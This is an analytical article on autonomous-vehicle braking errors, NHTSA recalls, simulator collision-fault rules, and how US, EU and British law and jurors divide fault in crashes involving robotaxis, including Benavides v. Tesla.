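Zoox reported each crash the next day and offered to discuss it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May, described in its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024). The agency noted that both crashes happened in daylight and within the conditions the system was designed for, and that both riders had minor injuries. It then asked Zoox for its records of hard braking, which Zoox identified using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration.

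These records added to what the crash reports had shown. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed the case, Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox had reported three of the four under the reporting order. NHTSA did not explain why the fourth was not reportable. The agency's table lists it only among the incidents that came from the manufacturer, so a count of crashes in the public files would have missed it.

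On 13 March 2025, Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles. It conceded that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard" and may also have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". Shepardson and Sophia of Reuters reported that the over-cautious reaction could happen when the Zoox's traffic light had just turned green and a bicyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

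No car had to return to a workshop, because Zoox had already updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless cars by 7 November, four months before the recall. It reported no further cases after 28 April. Zoox told NHTSA that it did not consider either problem a defect, because the situations were rare and the harm was slight. It filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position and in the interest of promoting transparency".

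### What it means to recall the car that someone hit

In all the crashes Zoox described, a motorcyclist ran into a Zoox, yet the Zoox was recalled. A recall concerns whether a product poses an unreasonable risk, so NHTSA doesn't have to decide whether the motorcyclist was riding carefully. If a car's brake lights fail and a tailgater hits it, the tailgater may be at fault, but the maker still has to repair the lights.

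NHTSA found only that the cars "contributed to" the collisions. Someone assigning fault for a crash considers what one rider did, whereas a safety regulator considers everyone who will ride behind these cars over the coming years. Some of those riders will follow too closely, and more of them will be injured if the cars brake for no reason.

The case is a weaker precedent than it may look. NHTSA closed it at the preliminary stage and never formally determined that the software was defective. Zoox filed the recall itself while disagreeing with the reasoning. Zoox's argument about rarity was also serious. Four collisions are few, but whether they are too few depends on the mileage, which NHTSA did not give in its closing summary.

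The investigation began with two reports of crashes in which another road user hit the automated car and nobody was badly hurt. The struck-vehicle filter can now keep reports of such crashes from NHTSA.

### Cruise's hard braking and Tesla's

NHTSA had looked at similar behaviour before, in a case separate from the dragging of the pedestrian. In December 2022, based on three crashes, it opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked inappropriately hard or became immobilised. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports that the agency reviewed 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software braked hard and found that the cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user.

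That is about one crash for every 760 hard stops, which gives a rough value for q in the braking rule. This value averages stops on empty streets with stops in front of a close follower. NHTSA also selected the stops by deceleration, not by whether they were appropriate, so the figures don't show how often Cruise braked unnecessarily.

In its August 2024 recall, Cruise gave three causes for the unexpected braking. Its software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, its sensors were less precise at very close range, or the software could react mistakenly to something ahead. Like the Zoox in San Francisco, a Cruise car could therefore brake by mistake because of someone behind. Cruise, like Zoox, had already changed its software. It demonstrated the improvement to NHTSA in February and May 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive, but the agency still asked for a recall in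 July.

The two investigations cover 14 crashes to which NHTSA judged that an automated car had contributed. Seven caused injuries, and all seven involved a vulnerable road user. People inside cars mostly escaped injury, though their cars were damaged, so a developer deciding how hard a car should brake should care a great deal about whether the vehicle behind has two wheels or four.

The agency was less worried about immobilised cars. None of the cases it reviewed had led to a crash or injury, and it judged that the danger depended mainly on where the car stood and whether other drivers could see it. That was a fair assessment of Cruise's record, but fourteen months later a Waymo stopped past the ramp on US 101.

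NHTSA does not always seek a recall for needless braking. In June 2026 it closed its long investigation of "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Teslas without requiring any action. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts incidents in about 25,900 cars. Typically, a car on a fast road with nothing ahead lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The agency identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely.

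A person in the driver's seat could correct a Tesla's mistake within a second or two, which nobody in a driverless car can do. The absence of collisions is less reassuring than it sounds because manufacturers have to report few minor driver-assistance crashes. The investigation also covered only 2021 and 2022 models, but both Teslas that trucks hit on freeways in October 2025 were 2020 models.

### Do drivers hit robotaxis more often?

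In early California records, another vehicle had hit the automated car from behind in 73% of crashes in automated mode, according to Goodall's *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (2021). Rear-end collisions of all kinds make up 33% of American crashes. This difference does not by itself show that automated cars were hit from behind more often, because the share can also rise when other kinds of crashes disappear. If a fleet never hit anything, all its crashes would involve someone hitting it, even if that happened no more often than before.

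Goodall's study, which used the state's mandatory crash forms, was the first to compare how often self-driving cars are hit from behind with national rates. A poster on the same study adds that the rate did not seem to have changed since reporting began in 2015, although developers kept improving their software. Either the drivers behind were the main problem, or developers were not fixing whatever the cars did that surprised those drivers. The data came from early test fleets, so the result is of limited use for judging today's robotaxis.

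More recent evidence suggests that sudden braking explains only part of the pattern. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted 322 crashes involving automated vehicles by what happened just before impact. The lead vehicle had stopped in 105 of them and was slowing down in only 35. However, a car that has just braked to a halt may count as stopped, so the 35 could understate how many crashes involved braking.

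Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected of human drivers over the same distance, which allows a rough estimate of how often Waymos are hit from behind per mile. Waymo's benchmark counts vehicles in crashes, and a human driver is as likely to be in the struck vehicle as in the striking one, so about 85 of the expected 169 would be cars hit from behind. If Jang's ratio holds for Waymo's injury crashes, other drivers hit the Waymo in about 78 of the 88. If Understanding AI's reading is typical, the number is close to 88.

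By this estimate, people rear-end Waymos and cause an injury about as often as they do with ordinary cars. Waymo's entire advantage in front-to-rear crashes comes from hitting the car ahead less often.

The estimate probably makes Waymo look better than it should, because its cars often have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty automated car and 44% of those with people aboard. If those shares applied to rear-end crashes and every Waymo had carried someone, Waymos would have been hit from behind in roughly 50% more injury crashes. The shares cover all types of crash, so the true correction could be much smaller.

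Jang looked for signs that abrupt braking attracts rear-end crashes, because that would distort the ratio of 0.121. The method uses the number of times others hit a car to estimate how much it drives, so if braking adds to that number, it makes a robotaxi's rate of hitting others look lower than it is. Jang found that automated cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes and human-driven cars in 65%, and concluded that the data did not show the bias. This test is weak because a car that is still slowing when someone hits it counts as moving, so the lower figure for automated cars fits abrupt braking at least as well as it fits no abrupt braking.

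### The opposite error

A developer can make a car less cautious, and NHTSA has investigated that too. In May 2026 it opened a case on Avride, whose cars carry passengers in Dallas through the Uber app. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one with an alleged minor injury. Agency staff reviewed video of each crash and saw cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them, failing to slow for stopped traffic and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA wrote that this may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

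Every Avride car had a person in the driver's seat, and the crashes happened anyway. Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles in August. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company explained that the software could make inaccurate sideways moves "with high confidence" and with so little warning that the operator had no time to take over. Avride fixed this by blocking lane changes when the software detects a possible conflict, and it finished installing the fix in April, before the investigation began. Avride therefore improved safety by making its cars more cautious, whereas Zoox had done so by making its cars brake less.

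Zoox's software has been both too cautious and not cautious enough. On 8 April 2025, less than a month after its braking recall, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the problem to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another vehicle would do at speeds above 40 mph. The software had predicted a collision that wasn't coming in San Francisco, but it failed to predict this one. Making the software more or less cautious doesn't fix poor prediction, and only shifts crashes between the front and rear of the car.

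Waymo has deliberately made its cars drive more assertively. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that by June 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco had begun to roll forward at crosswalks before a pedestrian had quite finished crossing. In December, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary for expanding in San Francisco. For example, a Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get round a delivery truck blocking its lane, as a human would.

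This fits the argument that a stopped car can be a hazard, and it is good evidence that Waymo considered its own cars too timid. Some people found the result alarming. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo had begun accelerating as soon as he was past its front. In September 2025, police in San Bruno pulled over an empty Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Bindley told NPR that the company had been clear that it did not intend its cars to break rules (*Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, 2025). These anecdotes don't show whether crashes rose or fell.

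The change certainly hadn't removed excessive caution. Understanding AI's reports begin in mid-August 2025, after the change had started, and its reporters still concluded that almost all of Waymo's possible mistakes since then came from stopping where it shouldn't or for too long. Waymo's cars have also shown too little caution. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

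### Fault in the simulator

Developers and researchers test driving software in simulators before it drives in real traffic, and many simulators have a rule that decides which collisions count against the software. A common one comes from nuPlan, a widely used benchmark that recreates scenes from recorded driving. Distelzweig and colleagues describe the version they use.

| How the collision happened | Does it count against the tested car? |
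|---|---|
| The tested car was stationary | No |
| The other vehicle was stationary | Yes |
| The tested car closed in on a vehicle ahead | Yes |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | Only if it was changing lanes |
| Side-on contact | Only if it was changing lanes |
| Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist | Always |

A car counts as stationary if it is moving slower than 0.1 m/s. It counts as changing lanes if it overlaps at least two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 metres. Requiring both overlap and drift avoids blaming cars on curved or narrow roads.

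The rule assigns fault oddly in some real crashes. It would hold the Waymo in Palo Alto at fault when a cyclist ran a red light and rode into its side, because contact with a cyclist always counts. It would not hold a car at fault for stopping in a live lane for no reason, and it would not cover the US 101 incident, since nothing touched the Waymo. It would rightly hold Avride at fault for its lane changes.

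Collisions from behind are excused because many simulators replay the recorded vehicles exactly as they drove. If the tested car goes more slowly than the original car did, the recorded vehicle behind cannot react and drives into it, so it would make no sense to blame the software for the collision.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how often this happens. They ran four driving programs through 656 pairs of simulated drives. Each pair had one drive with replayed traffic and one with vehicles that could brake for the tested car. With replayed traffic, 195 drives ended in a collision that their similar fault rule excused, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. The tested car had braked harder than 4 m/s² before only 6% of them, about a dozen. When the traffic could react, the number of excused collisions fell from 195 to nine.

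So the rule mostly excuses the simulator's own errors, and very little of what it excuses is sudden braking. But that doesn't show that sudden braking is harmless, because neither kind of simulated traffic includes drivers who can be caught by surprise. Replayed vehicles never react. Reactive ones use a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its current speed and the gap ahead, so they are never distracted. A real driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react might not brake in time where the simulated follower does. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

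Some benchmarks do penalize hard braking. Distelzweig and colleagues deduct points for discomfort whenever the car accelerates or brakes at more than 3 m/s² or changes its acceleration too abruptly. By their formula, two seconds of hard braking in an eight-second drive would lose a car about two points out of 100. But any collision ends the drive, so a car that provokes a rear-end collision before reaching its goal scores zero, even though the crash doesn't count toward its at-fault collision rate.

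The at-fault rate alone can mislead. A developer could tune its software to brake harder and more often, and see that rate fall while missing the crashes this causes behind the car. A simulated collision rate is useful evidence about defensive driving only if it includes collisions where the software is not judged at fault, and if the simulated drivers behind take as long to react as real ones.

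## Dividing responsibility into legal shares

A simulator's fault rule gives a yes-or-no result for each collision. A civil court can assign 30% of the fault for a crash to one party and 70% to another, and those percentages determine who pays. In most American states, one percentage point can decide whether an injured person recovers about half of their losses or nothing.

### The presumption against the driver behind

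Most claims between drivers are for negligence. The injured person has to prove that the other driver owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and harmed them as a result. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019) note in their British handbook, *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, that the duty is rarely contentious, because courts have long accepted that drivers owe one to other road users. The argument is usually about whether the driver was careless and whether that caused the harm.

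In a rear-end crash, many American courts presume that the rear driver was negligent. That driver can rebut the presumption with evidence of another explanation. Florida's courts accept a mechanical failure, a sudden and unexpected stop or lane change by the car in front, or a car in front that had stopped illegally. A sudden stop doesn't rebut the presumption if a careful driver should have expected it, as in slow traffic near a junction. In *Birge v. Charron* (2012), the Florida Supreme Court held that if there is evidence that the front driver was negligent too, the jury should weigh the fault of both.

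The presumption that the rear driver is at fault makes sense between two humans, since either can testify about why the front car stopped. A human driving behind a robotaxi knows only that its brake lights came on. The evidence that could rebut the presumption is mostly in the developer's logs.

Traffic law places duties on both drivers. California forbids following another vehicle more closely than is reasonable and prudent. It also forbids stopping or slowing suddenly without a signal when there is an opportunity to give one, and stopping on a road so as to block normal traffic unless safety or the law requires it. Germany's road code requires the driver behind to normally be able to stop even if the car ahead brakes suddenly, and forbids the driver ahead from braking hard without a compelling reason.

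A robotaxi's brake lights will usually satisfy the signalling rule. The other rules depend on why the car stopped, so a developer that says its car "broke no traffic law" by braking is also making a claim about why it braked. Mobileye's formula accounts only for how hard the car in front braked, not the reason, which is relevant under both California and German law.

Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that someone was careless if they broke a safety law, such as a traffic law, and caused the kind of harm that the law exists to prevent. They can rebut this presumption by showing that they did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

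### What the percentages are worth

If both sides were negligent, the jury has to divide the responsibility. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers that writes influential summaries of the law, lists two factors to consider in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*. They are the nature of each party's risky conduct, including whether they knew of the risk or were indifferent to it, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. The Restatement has no formula for turning these factors into percentages.

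In the earlier example, a human follows 15 metres behind a robotaxi at 30 mph. The robotaxi brakes at 7 m/s² for a plastic bag, and the human reacts after 1.5 seconds, hits the robotaxi at about 21 mph and suffers $100,000 of losses. The causal factor weighs about equally on both sides, since either could have prevented the crash. The human's conduct looks worse, since they could see how close they were and had time to drop back. The software has no state of mind, so the jury has to ask what the developer knew. If the robotaxi rarely makes this mistake, a reasonable split would be 70% for the human and 30% for the developer.

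The human's recovery then depends on the state's rule for claimants who were partly at fault.

| Rule | Follower 40% at fault | 50% at fault | 70% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault (California, Arizona, New York) | $60,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Modified, barred at 50% or more (Georgia, Colorado) | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
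| Modified, barred above 50% (Texas, Florida since 2023) | $60,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

Under contributory negligence, any real fault by the injured person bars a negligence claim. Under pure comparative fault, the court reduces the award by the injured person's share of the fault, however large that is. Most states use a modified version, which reduces the award in the same way but bars the claim once the injured person's share reaches a set limit.

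The reason for braking can move the follower from one column to another. If the robotaxi braked for a child, the developer probably has no share of the fault, and the follower recovers nothing anywhere. If the developer's records showed that its cars often braked hard for bags and it had done nothing about it, a jury might raise the developer's share to 50%. The follower would then recover $20,000 more in San Francisco and $50,000 more in Austin. Near the limit, a developer has a strong financial reason to dispute a few percentage points, and it holds the records that could change them.

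The developer can also claim for its own damage. In Texas, a robotaxi company that is 30% at fault can recover 70% of its repair bill from the injured driver of the following car, who recovers nothing.

### Suing a product or suing a driver

All this treats the robotaxi like a careless driver, but claims over harm caused by machines have usually been product liability claims. The injured person has to show that a defective design or the maker's failure to warn about a danger caused the harm.

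Florida uses two tests for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product is unreasonably unsafe without it. Under both tests, Florida juries must consider the technology that existed when the maker built the product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups point out a trade-off in their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in an appeal. A car that brakes automatically for more kinds of hazard will also brake more often for hazards that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it. A jury weighing alternative designs has to take that into account.

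A product liability claim is slow and expensive. The injured person normally needs experts, the company's engineering records and often a feasible alternative design, which makes little sense for a $3,000 bumper or a sore neck. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argue for handling everyday crashes through the simpler route of negligence and keeping product liability in its usual role.

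*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, by Koopman and Widen, proposes a legal fiction called the "computer driver". A jury could find negligence whenever the computer driver took less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would have taken in similar circumstances, and the company behind the software would pay. The injured follower in the example could prove negligence by showing that an attentive human would have recognised a plastic bag and driven on, without having to find the fault in the code.

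*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) adds a constitutional reason for the new category. In the United States, the federal government regulates equipment and the states regulate drivers. If the law treated driving software only as equipment, the power to decide who pays for crashes could shift to the federal government. The new category would keep that power with the states.

The standard of an attentive human driver may be too low for a machine. A robotaxi can track a motorcyclist behind it continuously, while a human only glances at the mirror, so a car that failed to use its tracking data might still match an attentive human. Product law handles this better, because a jury can consider what a better design would have done with the same information.

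Koopman and Widen treat avoiding negligent driving as a separate requirement from beating humans on average. A developer could object that this standard is too strict. Software that avoids most of the crashes humans cause may occasionally make an error that no human would, and the company would pay for the resulting crashes without getting credit for the ones its software prevented. But the law already treats human drivers this way. A driver with a clean thirty-year record is still liable if he causes a crash by running a red light.

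The fiction also provides no evidence. A jury comparing the robotaxi with a human still needs to know what was in the road, and without a witness or a dashcam, that information comes from the developer.

Fault is harder to divide when control passes between software and a person. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman want fixed rules for when responsibility shifts, and limits on blaming the human. Otherwise, they warn, the complexity of the handover could become an "overbroad liability shield" for conduct that would be negligent if a human did it.

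With no one in the driver's seat, that defence mostly disappears. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) wrote that in the crash of a truly autonomous truck, no human driver would take two-thirds of the blame, and the technology would be at fault. That is right about the truck's own driver, but in a rear-end crash the presumption of fault starts with the human driving the car behind.

### The pickup on US 101

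The people in the pickup that fell from US 101 could bring claims against both the Honda's driver and Waymo. California law forbids stopping on a freeway, with a few exceptions, including emergencies and disabled cars. The rule exists to prevent crashes like this one, so a court could presume that Waymo was negligent.

Waymo would have a weak argument if it replied that the stop was an emergency measure by a car that had reached a road it wasn't qualified to use. California doesn't let people rely on an emergency that their own carelessness created, and Waymo's routing error put the car there. The car also drove on after stopping.

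Bryant Walker Smith asked whether a stop in a no-stopping zone was lawful and whether a taxi would have stopped there. The two questions have different legal weight. An unlawful stop can create a presumption of negligence. What taxis do is evidence of custom, which helps a jury decide what is reasonable but doesn't settle it, because a whole trade can be careless. The Waymo that stopped past the ramp was able to move. A taxi might well have stopped there if its engine had died, but the law would probably have excused it, and the driver could have put on the hazard lights and called for help.

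The Honda's driver would also have trouble avoiding fault, because California allows a lane change only when it is reasonably safe. Waymo would probably argue that the driver's unsafe lane change was the true cause of the crash. But a foreseeable later mistake rarely removes an earlier party's liability altogether, and it is very foreseeable that a driver steering around a stopped car might misjudge a gap.

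Under the Restatement's factors, the Honda driver's conduct has the stronger causal connection to the crash, since the lane change led directly to the impact and four other vehicles had passed safely. Waymo's conduct looks worse on awareness, because the company had two minutes and 18 seconds to notice a car standing in a freeway lane, while the Honda's driver had seconds to decide. A jury that learned a remote assistant had been watching would probably raise Waymo's share. Juries could divide fault very differently, but a share of zero for Waymo would be surprising.

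Even a small share of fault could cost Waymo a lot. In California, each party at fault owes only its own percentage of damages for pain and suffering, but an injured person can collect all their financial losses from any one of those parties. Suppose the people in the pickup had $60,000 of medical bills and lost wages and $40,000 of pain and suffering, and a jury put 70% of the fault on the Honda's driver and 30% on Waymo. They could collect $72,000 from Waymo, which is the full $60,000 plus 30% of the $40,000. Waymo could then try to recover $42,000 from the Honda's driver, but would bear that amount itself if the driver couldn't pay.

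### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known jury verdict dividing fault between a human and driving software involved a Level 2 car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

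McGee settled with the victims separately and was not a defendant at the trial. The jury still found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33% in August 2025, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's part of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate victims.

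The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, and the compensation of about $42.6 million is a third of that. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share, so McGee was responsible for the other $86 million, which few private motorists could pay.

The plaintiffs said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, watched the driver with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. McGee told the jury he had been "potentially too comfortable" with the system, according to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). A crash expert testified that he regularly ignored Autopilot's warnings and stopped the car to reset the system when it locked him out.

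Tesla (2025) argued, in its motion against the verdict, that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and according to Tesla no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Judge Beth Bloom had already considered a version of this argument before the trial. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports her view that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he said he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

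Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so no fault of their own reduced their damages. But most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Teslas' drivers, and in most states a driver found 67% at fault would collect nothing, according to Marquette Law School. If McGee had been injured, he could in principle have claimed a third of his losses, because Florida still used pure comparative fault for lawsuits as old as this one. Under the rule Florida adopted in 2023, he would get nothing.

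### The data Tesla said it didn't have

Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot", a package of data from its cameras and other systems. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023, and Tesla replied that it had never received the complete package. In 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, five and a half years after the crash, a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

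The plaintiffs asked the judge to rule against Tesla outright, or at least to treat the defect as proved. Judge Bloom rejected both requests in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had negligently failed to find the data, but not that it had hidden the data on purpose, and the plaintiffs had everything three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to repay their related costs.

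In the video reconstructed from the snapshot, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs said it showed that the car failed to warn him. The plaintiffs also said the radar had picked up the parked SUV from more than 350 feet away.

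At 62 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 346 feet to stop. A warning at 350 feet could just have saved Benavides Leon if McGee had responded at once, but one at 170 feet would have come too late for any human to stop. As Tesla argued, an attentive driver would have seen the end of the road without a warning, but no one could tell without the data whether a warning could have helped an inattentive driver stop in time.

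The dispute may also have affected the verdict by inflaming the jury, as Tesla complained. The company said its handling of the data was irrelevant to the crash. Someone who knew the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the handling of the data probably had a "significant impact on the verdict".

A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advised Tesla owners to have their insurer keep the wreck until they know what happened. That is good advice for an owner, but someone who runs into a robotaxi can't keep the car with the evidence, because it belongs to the other side.

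### The appeal

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending and records the brief that business groups filed in support of Tesla in July.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the split of fault. Tesla says a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on nearly the same evidence in *Banner* in 2025. If that argument fails, Tesla says Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, which would cut $200 million to about $128 million. It also argues that the Constitution limits them further, to the amount of the compensation.

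Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the 33% share measures Tesla's responsibility for the crash relative to McGee's, while punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was. A company could bear a small share of the responsibility for a crash and still have behaved outrageously, though Tesla has a serious argument that it didn't.

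Even if the verdict is upheld, later juries won't have to divide fault the same way. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on Tesla. Many cases never reach a jury. Tesla settled another case in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026), so the public won't learn how a jury would have divided the fault.

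### Europe and Britain

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. The injured person must still prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove.

If the claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose this evidence or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

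The plaintiffs in Benavides asked for something similar and didn't get it, because they couldn't prove that Tesla had acted in bad faith. The directive's presumption for undisclosed evidence has no stated bad-faith requirement. It might not have helped them, since the data came out before trial, but it gives companies subject to it a much stronger reason to search their servers properly.

Some American states have milder versions of these presumptions. Florida lets a jury infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal use. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that this presumption survived an appeal in which the court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a Mustang that exploded.

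Under the directive, a court may reduce the award for the injured person's own fault, so the follower who was 70% to blame would still lose most of the $100,000. But a third party's contribution to the crash doesn't reduce what the company owes. On the Benavides jury's figures, Tesla would have owed all $129 million in compensation and would have had to seek McGee's share from him. The directive itself doesn't provide for punitive damages.

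In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a car that the government has recognised as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured people. They don't have to prove a defect or negligence, and it is enough if the car was a partial cause. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Glassbrook and colleagues deal separately with crashes outside the Act, where the injured person has to sue a driver for negligence in the usual way.

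If the injured person was partly at fault, British courts can still reduce the payment by the amount they would deduct in a claim against someone other than the insurer or owner. In effect, the court compares the claimant with an imaginary careless driver, which is close to Widen and Koopman's fiction. Britain has no 50% cut-off, so a follower with £100,000 of losses and 70% of the fault would receive £30,000.

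These rules differ most when nobody outside the company ever learns why the robotaxi braked.

| Type of claim | Who bears the cost of the missing data |
|---|---|
| American negligence claim by the driver behind | The driver, who may be unable to rebut the presumption |
| American product claim | The injured person, unless the state lets a jury infer a defect |
| EU product claim | The developer, if it withholds evidence that a court ordered it to disclose |
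| British claim against the insurer | Mostly the insurer, which pays first and has to pursue the developer |

An insurer is much better placed than an injured motorist to fight a developer over logs, because it has lawyers and engineers and can refuse to cover the next fleet. But under the British rule, the driver behind still needs the robotaxi's data to show that it braked for a plastic bag, and the insurer has a strong incentive to argue that the driver was following too closely.

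## How people assign blame between human and machine

Jurors, journalists and insurance adjusters mostly learn about a crash from somebody's account of it. Psychologists imitate this by asking people to read short stories about invented crashes and say how much blame each party deserves. They change one detail between versions, such as whether a person or software was driving. Readers blamed the human more in some experiments and the machine more in others. Much of this difference comes from where the stories placed the human.

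### When a person and software share a car

The best-known result comes from *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020). Participants read stories about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the first one erred. Either driver could be a person or software, and the car always killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, readers blamed that driver about 60 points more than the other on a 100-point scale, and whether the driver was human made no reliable difference.

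In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, with the main driver staying on course towards the pedestrian and the second driver failing to swerve. Readers of these stories blamed the person more than the software. The researchers ran this comparison five times.

| Readers | What they read | Extra blame on the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 786 online workers | Short story | 16.9 |
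| 382 online workers | Short story | 17.5 |
| 389 online workers | Short story with a choice between killing five people and killing one | 3.6 |
| 375 people | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 2,000 people, representative of the US population | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

The last group most resembles a jury pool, and its ratings differ only slightly, at about 66 points for the software and 68.5 for the person. Awad and colleagues warned that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when car and driver both err, but a 2.6-point gap is weak evidence for that. The Benavides jury assigned the driver 67% of the responsibility, a much larger difference in the same direction.

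Another comparison better supports their warning. Software got 75.6 points for failing to avoid the pedestrian when it drove alone and 59.5 when it had a human supervisor. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with the representative sample.

Readers also blame drivers who had little chance of preventing the crash. In another online experiment, 250 people read about a partially automated car that drove itself without trouble for a long time, then met a sudden hazard and required its driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. The driver was alert in some versions, while in others they had been distracted by the entertainment system or their own thoughts for a few seconds or for minutes.

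Readers understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to act, but still gave them about 10 points more blame than alert drivers. Drivers whose minds wandered got as much blame as those distracted by the entertainment system. Readers put far less blame on the car and its manufacturer, and didn't shift any to them when the driver was less able to intervene. They seem to have asked whether the driver was supervising the car rather than whether the driver could have avoided the crash.

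People may blame a car's occupant simply because the car has a steering wheel. In four experiments, *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* found that observers held a person more responsible if the person could in theory have taken control, even when there was no time to do it. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable*, found that people assign some responsibility even to the occupants of fully automated cars, because they expect occupants to foresee the possible consequences of using one.

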